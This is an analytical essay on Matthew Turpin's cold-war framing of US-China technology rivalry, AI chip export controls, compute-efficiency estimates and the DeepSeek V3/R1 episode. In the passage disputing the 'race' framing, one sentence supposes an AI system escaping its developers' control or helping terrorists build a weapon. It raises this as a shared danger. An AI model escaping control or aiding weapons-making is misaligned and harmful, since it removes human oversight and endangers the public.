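# Matthew Turpin on AI as a technology race between the United States and China

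## Who Matthew Turpin is and why he sees a cold war with China

Matthew Turpin is an American China policy analyst, a retired Army officer and a former official in the first Trump administration. He argues that the United States and China are already in a cold war, that technology is one of the main areas of conflict, and that advanced computer chips give the United States leverage over China. Much of the American case for treating artificial intelligence as a race with China rests on similar premises.

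He came to the subject through the military. According to the Hoover Institution's profile *Matthew Turpin*, he served more than 22 years in the Army and taught history at West Point. He ran crisis planning at Pacific Command in Honolulu from 2010 to 2013, then advised the chairman and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, on China from 2013 to 2017. While in that advisory role, he also worked on the Defense Innovation Initiative, a Pentagon programme on how rivalry between great powers affected defence and what role new technology should play. He retired in 2017 as a lieutenant colonel.

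In 2018 and 2019 Turpin was China director at the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy and security staff, and senior adviser on China to the secretary of commerce. His job was to get government departments to agree on a China policy and carry it out. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that the American turn to "competition" with China began in Trump's first term, with the National Security Strategy of 2017 and the National Defense Strategy of 2018. The government still had to put this new policy into practice when Turpin arrived.

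He is now a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, and writes a weekly newsletter, China Articles, which The Wire China says government officials read avidly. He is also a senior adviser at Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to the US military and other agencies. The company has a commercial interest in defence AI. According to Daniel (2023), *There's a 'tech war' brewing between the U.S. and China*, government customers accounted for $302 million of its $533 million revenue in the second quarter of that year.

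### Compute, AI chips and export controls

Compute is the computing power that developers use to create and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors such as Nvidia's H100 that are built for the calculations these models need. Training uses compute to produce a model from data, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs improve. Inference, which is running the finished model to get answers, uses compute again with every question. Newer "reasoning" models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, so inference takes more compute. ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* gives the example of a query that used to take one second and now takes ten, during which nobody else can use those processors.

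Export controls are rules that forbid companies from sending listed goods or technology abroad, or require them to get a licence first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers most US export controls (Steinfeld, 2025). Turpin therefore advised the cabinet secretary responsible for the controls that now matter most to his argument.

### A cold war as a condition

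Turpin set out that argument in August 2023, in an interview with the Hoover Institution about *Silicon Triangle*, a report on semiconductors and the security of the United States and Taiwan. He and the China specialist Robert Daly had written a chapter of the report on China's "nonmarket behavior", by which they mean subsidies, industrial espionage and pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology in return for access to Chinese customers. These practices let Chinese companies undersell competitors who have to make a profit. The interviewer, Kharis Templeman, said the chapter's larger claim was that the two countries are in a new cold war whether or not Americans like the name, and that China is an adversary that hopes eventually to replace America as the leading power.

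Asked to defend this, Turpin defined a cold war as "a geopolitical condition" in which two rivals compete vigorously in every domain (economic, commercial, technological, ideological, informational) while avoiding direct military conflict. He took the idea from an essay George Orwell wrote about two months after the atomic bombings of Japan. In this account, nuclear weapons make both sides unconquerable. Both still want an advantage, but each considers open war far too damaging, so they compete in less dangerous ways. A cold war is therefore a situation governments find themselves in, and Washington could be in one even if it handled the rivalry badly or refused to use the term.

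The definition does not prove much on its own, since nuclear deterrence also restrains pairs of states that compete only a little. Turpin calls the US-China rivalry a cold war because of China's motive. He holds that Chinese leaders regard the liberal international order, which the United States helped build and maintains, as an existential threat because they see it as "purpose built to undermine regimes like theirs" and to favour democracies. In his view, they therefore feel a deep need to change how the system works, and any change that suits them puts the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. This is his reading of how Beijing thinks, and he quotes no Chinese leader to support it. His evidence is what China has done, which could also be interpreted more mildly. Turpin himself says that Beijing saw the American, European and Japanese lead in semiconductors as a vulnerability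 to its own security, and a government with purely defensive aims would also want to close such a gap.

Turpin argues that China needs a technological advantage before it can set the rules of the international system, and that to get one it must stop the United States and its allies from having a "chokehold" on the most advanced technologies. He points to Made in China 2025, the industrial plan that Beijing published in 2015, which put semiconductors at its centre. He spends less time on how a technological lead turns into power over rules, though he does make clear that a state that relies on its rival for an essential input has to fear losing it.

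Turpin sees a cold war even though the United States and China trade on an enormous scale, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union hardly traded. "Economic decoupling is the product of a cold war," he says, meaning that it happens as the two sides wage one. Each side tries to make the other dependent while reducing its own dependence. Over the years this weakens the economic ties between them, even if nobody decides to end them.

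By 2023 he could point to some early signs that this prediction was coming true. The law firm Dentons had just separated from its China business, and the venture capital firm Sequoia had announced the same a couple of months before. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, had put conflict over Taiwan and US-China competition at the top of its list of geopolitical risks, though such a ranking shows what investors worry about, which is weaker evidence than what they do. In *On the road*, an August 2024 issue of his newsletter, he told readers that research by the consultancy Rhodium had settled that supply chains really were moving away from China. He conceded that some of the apparent shift was Chinese goods passing through third countries. Turpin also holds Beijing mostly responsible for the retreat of foreign investors, because it has subordinated its economy to security, and treats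 American policy as a secondary cause.

Turpin says he would change his mind about the cold war if the United States concluded that China had stopped trying to reshape the international order to protect authoritarian rule, or if China stopped believing that the United States will defend that order and promote democracy. He finds neither very likely.

### Chips as a military technology

Turpin sees semiconductors as the oldest part of the cold war over technology. He notes that they were first used in the space programme and in ballistic missiles, and only later in consumer electronics. The US government restricted their export from the start because it saw them as a lasting advantage over the Soviet Union. In his account, controls on chips are the norm, and the exception was the 1990s and early 2000s, when Washington relaxed them for China. It did so because China was becoming the world's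 centre of electronics manufacturing, and factories that assemble advanced devices need advanced chips. He says China then used that position to obtain chips for its military as well.

He also insists that the reaction began before Donald Trump took office. Days before the 2016 election, Penny Pritzker, President Obama's commerce secretary, gave a speech on Chinese practices in the chip industry that Turpin regards as a roadmap for what followed. Obama blocked the Chinese purchase of Aixtron, a German maker of chip-manufacturing tools, as one of his last acts in office. The Trump administration soon blocked the Chinese purchase of Lattice, an American chip company. Three administrations from both parties moved in the same direction, which makes it harder to attribute the policy to one president's temperament.

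Turpin himself points out that much of what the American military uses today runs on old chips. A destroyer from the early 2000s contains electronics from that period, and many aircraft also have electronics as old as they are. China already knows how to make such chips, and he expects it to respond to controls on the newest ones by flooding the market with subsidised older ones, driving out the Western firms that depend on selling them. He and Daly want tariffs in place before that happens, since American trade law mostly allows action only after companies have lost sales and workers. So a ban on advanced chips, though it protects future weapons, may make the supply of parts for current ones less secure.

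Turpin sorts the tools of economic statecraft into three channels, according to what crosses the border. A government can use export controls to stop a product from leaving. It can stop a rival from buying the company that makes the product. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which dates from the 1970s, reviews such purchases. A government can also stop its own citizens from taking money and know-how abroad to build a competing company. Each channel gives a rival a way around restrictions on the other two. A rival who cannot buy a chip may try to buy the chipmaker, and one who can do neither may find an American investor to help start a new chipmaker.

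The third channel was largely open to China until August 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order to restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. Turpin called the order "a tentative first step" and not nearly enough. He said the Treasury would need about a year to write rules for a problem officials had known about for years. He wanted Congress to put the restrictions into law, as it had done with CFIUS after the executive branch set it up.

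Turpin thinks the decisive change came in the first channel on 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to the most advanced chips. Earlier controls named specific users. If officials saw a company passing advanced chips to a Chinese military unit, they restricted that company, but "another front company could be stood up almost immediately". The October rule covered every customer in China. Turpin says Washington drew the line at about 14 nanometres (chip generations are named by length, and smaller numbers are newer) and left older types unrestricted because China could already make them.

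He compares this to the controls of the first Cold War, particularly those of CoCom, the Coordinating Committee through which Western governments agreed on what to keep from the Soviet bloc. One country's controls are of little use if another country sells the same thing. Turpin credits the Biden administration with forming a similar process with Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and, increasingly, South Korea. The two arrangements are similar, but less so than he suggests. CoCom was a standing committee with common lists, while the new arrangement depends on Washington persuading each government in turn. In 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses warn Congress against AI chip sales to China*, Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, was still asking Congress to press the Dutch and the Japanese to match American controls fully. China also assembles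 much of what the Western electronics industry sells, whereas the Soviet bloc was outside that industry.

In the interview, Turpin says that cars, aerospace, consumer electronics and military technology depend on chips, but he never mentions artificial intelligence by name. His reasoning extends easily to AI, though he does not make that connection there, because AI chips are among the most advanced and developers cannot train or run large models without them. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 restrictions* (2025), twenty policy and security specialists, including Pottinger but not Turpin, described America's lead in AI as an economic and military edge. Their reasoning resembles Turpin's account of the 1990s. They argued that Chinese policy moves commercial technology quickly into military use, so chips sold for online shopping will end up serving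 autonomous weapons, surveillance and battlefield decisions.

### The dispute over calling AI a race

Turpin speaks of a rivalry and a contest, and does not use the word "race" in the interview. American politicians use it constantly, and many specialists think it misleads them. In the Brookings Institution's *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said that the idea "flattens everything", and David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mostly agreed. Their main reason is that the two countries want different things. The large American laboratories are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do any mental task a person can, while Chinese policy aims to put existing AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. Edelman added that in the United States the idea of a race is often used to justify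 policies after the fact, though he thinks it is more deeply rooted in Chinese policy.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* criticizes governments and companies for treating the competition as zero-sum without a clear idea of what winning would be. One popular answer in Washington has been that the first country to reach AGI wins for good. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, that belief helped motivate the Biden administration's policy of containment. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, calls this idea false in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* and blames it for overspending, too much focus on controlling compute, and making the United States an unfriendly partner.

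An AI system that escaped its developers' control, or helped terrorists make a weapon, would threaten both Chinese and Americans. A government convinced it must win the AI race has a motive to skip tests that slow its developers down and to keep what it learns about accidents to itself.

The best reply is that one side cannot end a rivalry while the other is still pursuing it. Pottinger (2026) told a House committee that in 2024 Xi Jinping called technology "the main battleground" of geostrategic competition. Xi's words supply some of the evidence missing from Turpin's interview, which quotes no Chinese leader, and they count for more than the more forceful American statements. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, testified in April 2026 that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win the century, but this forecast still does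 not define what winning would mean.

Turpin's version holds up better against the critics than theirs does. He describes a condition, which needs no finishing line and doesn't require both sides to want the same thing. If China puts its effort into spreading AI through industry, that is economic competition, which his definition already covers. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, allows for this in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026) by distinguishing three races, for the most capable models, for use at home and for use abroad. The charge of zero-sum thinking does apply to Turpin, though, because two states that each try to make the other dependent cannot both succeed. His reasoning also has no obvious stopping point, since chips are in nearly everything. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the small yard high fence* raises this same concern, that a policy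 meant for a few technologies has come to cover whole supply chains, as if economic and national security were the same thing.

The record on shared dangers is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* disputes that the United States must choose between caution and winning, because safety rules have too small an effect on the outcome to matter. The rivals have also reached some agreement. Biden and Xi made a joint statement on the security risks of AI in November 2024, two years into the chip controls. In China-US Focus, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, calls it their first substantive one on the subject. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties while CoCom was operating, so talks between rivals are not evidence against a cold war in Turpin's sense.

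The two governments took up AI again in 2026. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it was on the agenda with trade and Taiwan when President Trump hosted Xi for a three-day summit in Washington. By early October there was also a new US-China AI dialogue, and in his Hoover Institution interview Chorzempa considered what it could achieve.

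## Why chips are the point of pressure

The case for using chips as leverage over Chinese AI has four steps. AI capability depends on data, algorithms and compute. Only compute comes as a physical good that officials can count and withhold. A few companies in the United States and allied countries make the best chips and the machines that produce them. If those companies stop selling, a rival's progress in AI slows. Turpin's 2023 interview supports the last two steps, but only for semiconductors in general. The first two steps rest on other people's arguments because no statement by Turpin about AI compute has turned up, though his weekly newsletter may well contain one.

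### From AI models to a few factories

Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, did much to popularise the idea that compute comes first. The critical essay *DeepSeek vs Deep State* summarises his view that a country needs data, algorithms and compute much as a nuclear force needs bombers, missiles and submarines. Because money spent on one is not available for the others, a government has to decide which to prioritise, and Buchanan chose compute.

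Compute is the easiest of the three to withhold. Anyone can copy a data set, and a training method spreads as soon as somebody publishes it or changes employer. A chip sits in one building, and only a handful of factories could have made it. (A developer can still rent it from another country, which later became one of the main ways around the controls.)

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, sees the controls as AI policy more than semiconductor policy. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 processors and cites experts who think a single leading model could need millions by 2030. David Feith, a former Trump administration official, argues in a piece for the Hudson Institute that compute will probably decide the competition, although China has world-class engineers and enormous energy resources.

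Turpin starts with the supply chain. He described the Biden administration's controls as an attempt to target "choke point technologies" whose effects spread to many other industries. A chokepoint is an input that a rival needs, cannot easily replace and can get from only a few suppliers. AI chips fit that description, and so do several of the inputs needed to make them. Nvidia designs the leading chips in California, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. HBM has only three major suppliers. Chip factories depend on machines from Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on a chip.

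Chipmaking machines are probably the tightest chokepoint. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that without foreign tools, Chinese chip and memory makers could not produce even the small amounts they do today. A country that buys the machines can make its own chips instead of having to keep buying new ones as the old ones age.

Few specialists expect denying China chips to do more than delay it, and Turpin's forecast for advanced chips was also limited in time. Gregory Allen wrote in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* in March 2025 that controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts to build an alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, agrees that controls can delay China and argues that lasting American leadership depends on sustained investment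 in innovation.

### Turpin's two forecasts

In August 2023 Turpin told the Hoover Institution that the United States would probably keep China from catching up in the most advanced chips, "at least in the near to medium term". He also predicted that Beijing would put its money into older chips instead.

Within weeks Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro smartphone. According to CSIS, its main chip came from Huawei's design subsidiary and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC had made the chip on a 7-nanometre process, which is much more advanced than the 14-nanometre limit Turpin had given for the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that the Commerce Department had set its limits too loosely to stop China, which was still importing billions of dollars' worth of advanced chipmaking equipment. Whether this counted as catching up depends on the measure, since Turpin's interviewer,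 Kharis Templeman, had already listed 7-nanometre chips among the older types that China might come to dominate.

Three years later, China is still at roughly that stage. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which examines competition with China, reported in 2026 that the country still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. It credits the ban on EUV machines, which the first Trump administration arranged with the Dutch government in 2019. The committee wants tighter controls, so it has reason to stress both how well early controls worked and how much damage the gaps have done. Its statements about SMIC are also hard to reconcile. It writes that SMIC has yet to produce advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculations, in volume, but it also cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese factories keep up 7-nanometre production for phones and AI by fitting older ASML machines with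 parts from the secondary market.

The committee cites a Reuters report that Huali Microelectronics is preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (Khalid, 2026) reports that Huawei is building plants in Shenzhen that aim to produce chips of the same generation commercially as early as 2026, and that Chinese toolmakers have matured faster than seemed plausible a few years ago. All of this would give China more chips of a generation it can already make, but would not in itself bring it to the next generation.

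Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. The committee quotes American officials who thought the company could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis, in a study of Huawei's production, expected it to be able to make millions within a year. The two may be counting different things, since some Huawei processors combine two pieces of silicon and production capacity is not the same as finished products. Some of the silicon came from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which made nearly three million pieces for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that passed them to Huawei. SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit Huawei next, and the committee also reports that CXMT, China's main memory maker, has not reached mass production of HBM.

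Quality is also a limit. The committee rates Huawei's leading chip, the Ascend 910C, as comparable to Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was less worried about advanced chips than before, but he had good reason to sound confident when reporting to the head of state. Turpin's first forecast has held so far.

Turpin's second claim is harder to judge. China spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment and services in 2024, according to the committee, and its share of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV, rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. Purchases on that scale fit a build-up in older chips, but they also fit an effort to get around the controls, because the same machines can make 7-nanometre chips if a factory runs the silicon through them several times. The figures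 also reveal little about how many older chips China makes or whether it has driven competitors out. Turpin was probably right that a lot of money would go into mature production, but Huawei's and Huali's plans suggest that Beijing has been paying for both older and advanced chips at the same time.

Turpin worried about older chips partly because chipmakers use the revenue from them to fund the next generation. New chips, he explained, sell in small numbers at first because few products use them yet. If subsidised Chinese competitors took the revenue from older chips, the companies behind the chokepoint would weaken. He also noted that China can keep foreign parts out of the electronics it assembles, as it had begun to do with memory from the American company Micron. AI chips no longer follow the pattern of slow early sales. The committee reports that demand for HBM in 2026 exceeds supply,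 so the newest products sell out at once and can fund their own successors. Turpin's concern still applies to companies that depend mainly on sales of older chips.

China's domestic chip output will matter more with time. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) projects that, on current policy, the computing power installed in the United States in 2027 will be six or seven times the total available to Chinese firms. It estimates that with strict enforcement the ratio in 2030 could be anywhere from 5 to 17, depending mainly on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

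### How far better methods make up for fewer chips

Chinese developers can also get more out of the chips they have by improving algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. According to *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, the compute needed for a given performance has halved about every eight months over twelve years. That is about 18 halvings, or a reduction of roughly 262,000-fold.

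If a developer has a tenth of its rival's compute and buys no more chips, it must become ten times as efficient to do what the rival can do today. That is about 3.3 doublings, which would take about 27 months at eight months each.

Newer estimates of the wait are shorter. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama. Each family was built with the same methods but varying amounts of compute, so the differences show what compute alone contributes. The leading models improved faster than their extra compute could explain, and they attribute the rest to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold compute deficit takes about 15 months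 to make up.

That figure is very uncertain. Two of the Llama families imply gains of four- or fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of threefold a year, close to RAND's rate. The table shows how long it would take at each rate to make up a tenfold deficit and a sixfold one, which is near Rhodium's figure for 2027.

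| Gain in efficiency | Tenfold deficit | Sixfold deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Double every eight months (RAND) | 27 months | 21 months |
| Threefold a year (earlier estimate) | 25 months | 20 months |
| Sixfold a year (Ho and colleagues, central estimate) | 15 months | 12 months |
| Fiftyfold a year (Ho and colleagues, upper end) | 7 months | 5 to 6 months |

These are the times it takes to reach the leader's present position, and the leader will have advanced further by then. If effective compute is chips multiplied by efficiency, a leader with 100,000 chips and a follower with 10,000 start at a ratio of ten to one. If both adopt methods that are ten times as efficient, the follower has the equivalent of 100,000 of the old chips and the leader a million, so the ratio is still ten to one. RAND makes the same point about American companies, which can apply DeepSeek's discoveries to far larger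 stocks of chips and may already have made similar discoveries in private.

On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, a tenfold difference in training compute is worth about 0.39 points, roughly two thirds of the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The best models gain about 0.55 points a year, because developers add compute as well as improving their methods. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, growing at the same rate, would therefore trail by about eight months. That lead is real but short, and it gets shorter as methods improve faster.

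The ratio can shrink if Chinese developers find methods that they keep to themselves, or if they put a larger share of their chips into one model than American companies do. It can grow if the best methods work better at large scale. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. The design might save 10 percent of the compute in a small training run and do four times as well as the older design in a very large one. The developer with more chips would then benefit more from the same published idea.

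### What the rest of the compute is for

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. This seems at first to weaken the case for chip controls. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) wrote that Anthropic staff confirmed this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Another user replied that the company's largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

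An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 of these chips 100 days. That is roughly a seventh of even the low estimate of Huawei's output for 2025, if its chips perform as the committee believes. Linking so many Chinese chips together and writing the software for them is hard, but a shortage of chips alone would not prevent China from training one model of this size. This calculation also makes forecasts that a single model will need millions of chips look less certain.

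Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if research is counted separately from the final training run. RAND compares training to chemistry, where a laboratory tries many mixtures and discards most of them before it finds the formula. Developers find better algorithms through such experiments, so a developer short of chips tests fewer ideas and may improve its methods more slowly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of AI companies' research spending.

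Anthropic's spending supports the same conclusion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, the 10^26-operation run would cost about $210 million, or 2 percent of that quarter's spending. Even several such runs would leave most of the money for experiments and serving customers.

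Critics of the controls reply that scarcity makes engineers inventive. RAND answers that if this were true, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the companies with the most chips also have the most money and attract the best researchers. Scarcity may well push developers to be more efficient while limiting how many ideas they can test, and the evidence does not show which effect is larger.

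Compute also limits how many people a company can serve. With a tenth of the chips, it can run the same model for about a tenth as many users, or serve more users with less step-by-step reasoning for each. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* therefore treats the number of chips as just as important as their quality, noting that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still run on Nvidia's older H200. Serving users also helps research, because developers can train later models on some of what earlier ones produce. Chinese companies partly avoid the limit on how many people they can serve by releasing open-weight models, which users abroad can download and run on their own chips.

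## What DeepSeek's January 2025 models showed about the controls

Two open-weight models from DeepSeek, a lab owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, made the chip controls a subject of public argument. V3, a general-purpose language model, came out in December 2024. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed on 20 January 2025.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it did worse on factual questions in English. It answered 59.1 percent of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. R1 answered 71.5 percent correctly and solved 79.8 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. CSET described R1 as matching the leading American models at a lower cost.

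DeepSeek taught its model to reason largely by trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that answered each training question 16 times while a program checked the final answers. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes answers like the right ones more likely. Nobody had to write out solutions for the model to copy, and DeepSeek saved the memory and compute that the usual method uses to run a second large network to evaluate the first. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

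By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's American app store, according to CSIS. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent that day, taking nearly $600 billion off its market value. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* puts the loss across American technology stocks at $1 trillion. Investors feared that demand for Nvidia's processors would fall if good models needed fewer of them, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call". The shares had mostly recovered by the time CSET reviewed the episode a month later. DeepSeek had published its cost figure in December, so R1 and the app's sudden popularity did more to cause the panic than any news about cost.

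### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) measures the model's training in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Training took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, or 2.664 million for all 14.8 trillion tokens. Training the model to handle longer documents added 119,000 GPU-hours and the final tuning added 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s could do all of it in about 57 days.

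This figure is the cost of one successful training run. DeepSeek states in its report that it excludes earlier research and trial runs, and the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that it also omits data centres, staff and the purchase of chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, eleven times the reported figure. R1's additional training was a further cost.

The figure is believable for the final training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's published size and amount of training text and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing. This kind of check can't show how many other chips DeepSeek owned.

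V3 still took remarkably little computing to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better but took 30.84 million hours on H100s, eleven times as many hours as V3. Most of the difference probably comes from one design choice. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion, also about eleven times as many, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text.

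### How DeepSeek fits Turpin's argument

No public statement by Turpin about DeepSeek has turned up, though he may have discussed it in his newsletter or in his April 2025 interview with The Wire China. His 2023 remarks still give some basis for inferring how he would interpret it.

Turpin's forecast was about whether China could catch up in advanced chips. DeepSeek's success does not contradict it, because V3 ran on chips that an American company had designed. Turpin also expected the controls to need constant revision. In the Hoover Institution interview, he described an "action counteraction cycle" and said that BIS was "continuously trying to adjust" its rules. On those premises, a Chinese success with chips that the rules had missed is a reason to tighten the rules.

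The DeepSeek case exposes a weakness in Turpin's account of the October 2022 controls. He welcomed them because they covered the whole of China, which made front companies useless. But they applied only to chips above certain technical limits. Nvidia slowed the connections between H100s to get under the limits and sold the result as the H800. A redesigned chip could therefore get around these controls, as front companies had got around earlier ones. The H800 was still legal to export when Turpin gave the interview in August 2023.

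### The case that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Nine days after R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating Chinese progress, because engineers who cannot buy enough compute learn to work with less. The best evidence is V3's engineering, which a company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to attempt. V3 is a mixture of experts, so different parts of the model sit on different machines and must constantly exchange data, a task at which the H800 is weak. DeepSeek's programmers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while the data was in transit, which hid nearly all of the delay. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory and are faster to process.

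The largest saving is harder to credit to the controls. Google researchers had described a large mixture-of-experts system, GShard, by 2021, before the banned H100 chips existed, and DeepSeek presents its design as a refinement of such systems in its report. American companies also have a strong incentive to cut computing bills that run into billions.

Even where scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient, the controls may still have left it with less effective compute. If a lab could get only a fifth of the chips it would otherwise have bought, and the shortage pushed its engineers to double their efficiency, it would have two fifths of the effective compute it could have had. The controls backfired only if the efficiency gains they caused outweighed the loss of chips, and nobody has measured either for DeepSeek.

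If the scarcity argument is right, Chinese developers should keep closing the gap without many more chips and complain less about the shortage over time.

### The case that the controls had not yet bitten

The dates favour this explanation. According to RAND's commentary in The Wire China, the Commerce Department realised within a month of the October 2022 rule that it did not block the H800, but did not ban the chip until October 2023. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* notes that DeepSeek had bought its H800s by then, so it developed V3 with chips that the original rule had failed to block.

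RAND adds that DeepSeek would otherwise have had to use the H20, a weaker chip that does calculations 6.7 times more slowly than the H100. If training time grows in proportion, the run that took 57 days on 2,048 H800s would have taken about 380 days on the same number of H20s. DeepSeek could still have finished in 57 days by buying nearly 14,000 H20s. Such a control therefore adds cost and delay to training a single model but does not prevent it.

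DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", in the translation quoted in IFP's *The H20 Problem*. He said this before V3 made him famous, and a chip shortage is an odd thing to admit to investors and customers if it isn't real, though a founder may like to stress how little he had to work with. Other Chinese specialists agreed. *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates notes from a closed meeting on 26 January, where dozens of Chinese researchers and investors discussed the new models and the view was that no company had enough compute.

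Helen Toner of CSET, a former OpenAI board member, said in an interview with Goldman (2025), *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*, that lifting the controls would be a "huge victory" for China. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise rejected the idea that better training methods make chip restrictions futile, in *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025).

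On this view, China's position should worsen as the H800s age and American companies install newer chips. A developer in DeepSeek's situation would either fall further behind or have to find compute elsewhere.

### The case that the controls leaked

Some critics accept the purpose of the controls but fault their execution. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) concluded that DeepSeek had used "gaps and lags" in the rules to get its hardware. RAND notes that by early February the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House China committee had written a joint letter raising the same concern.

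Gaps in the export controls explain how DeepSeek could get H800s legally, but not whether it also had banned chips. In April 2025 the same university's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) reported no technical evidence that it did. The researchers could not confirm the claim about 2,048 H800s, but calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on them. They also said it is very hard to tell from a finished model which chips trained it, so the lack of technical evidence does not rule out banned chips. The Information later reported that DeepSeek was using banned Nvidia chips, according to a Hacker News post by the user goodway, *DeepSeek uses banned Nvidia chips for AI model, report says*. That allegation concerns a later model and does not change what V3 needed.

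OpenAI made a different accusation, telling the *Financial Times* that it had evidence DeepSeek had used OpenAI's model to train a competitor. The Hoover Institution lists the report, dated 28 January 2025, among its China reading. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. If DeepSeek did it on a large scale, V3 depended partly on compute in American data centres that is not counted in the 2.788 million hours.

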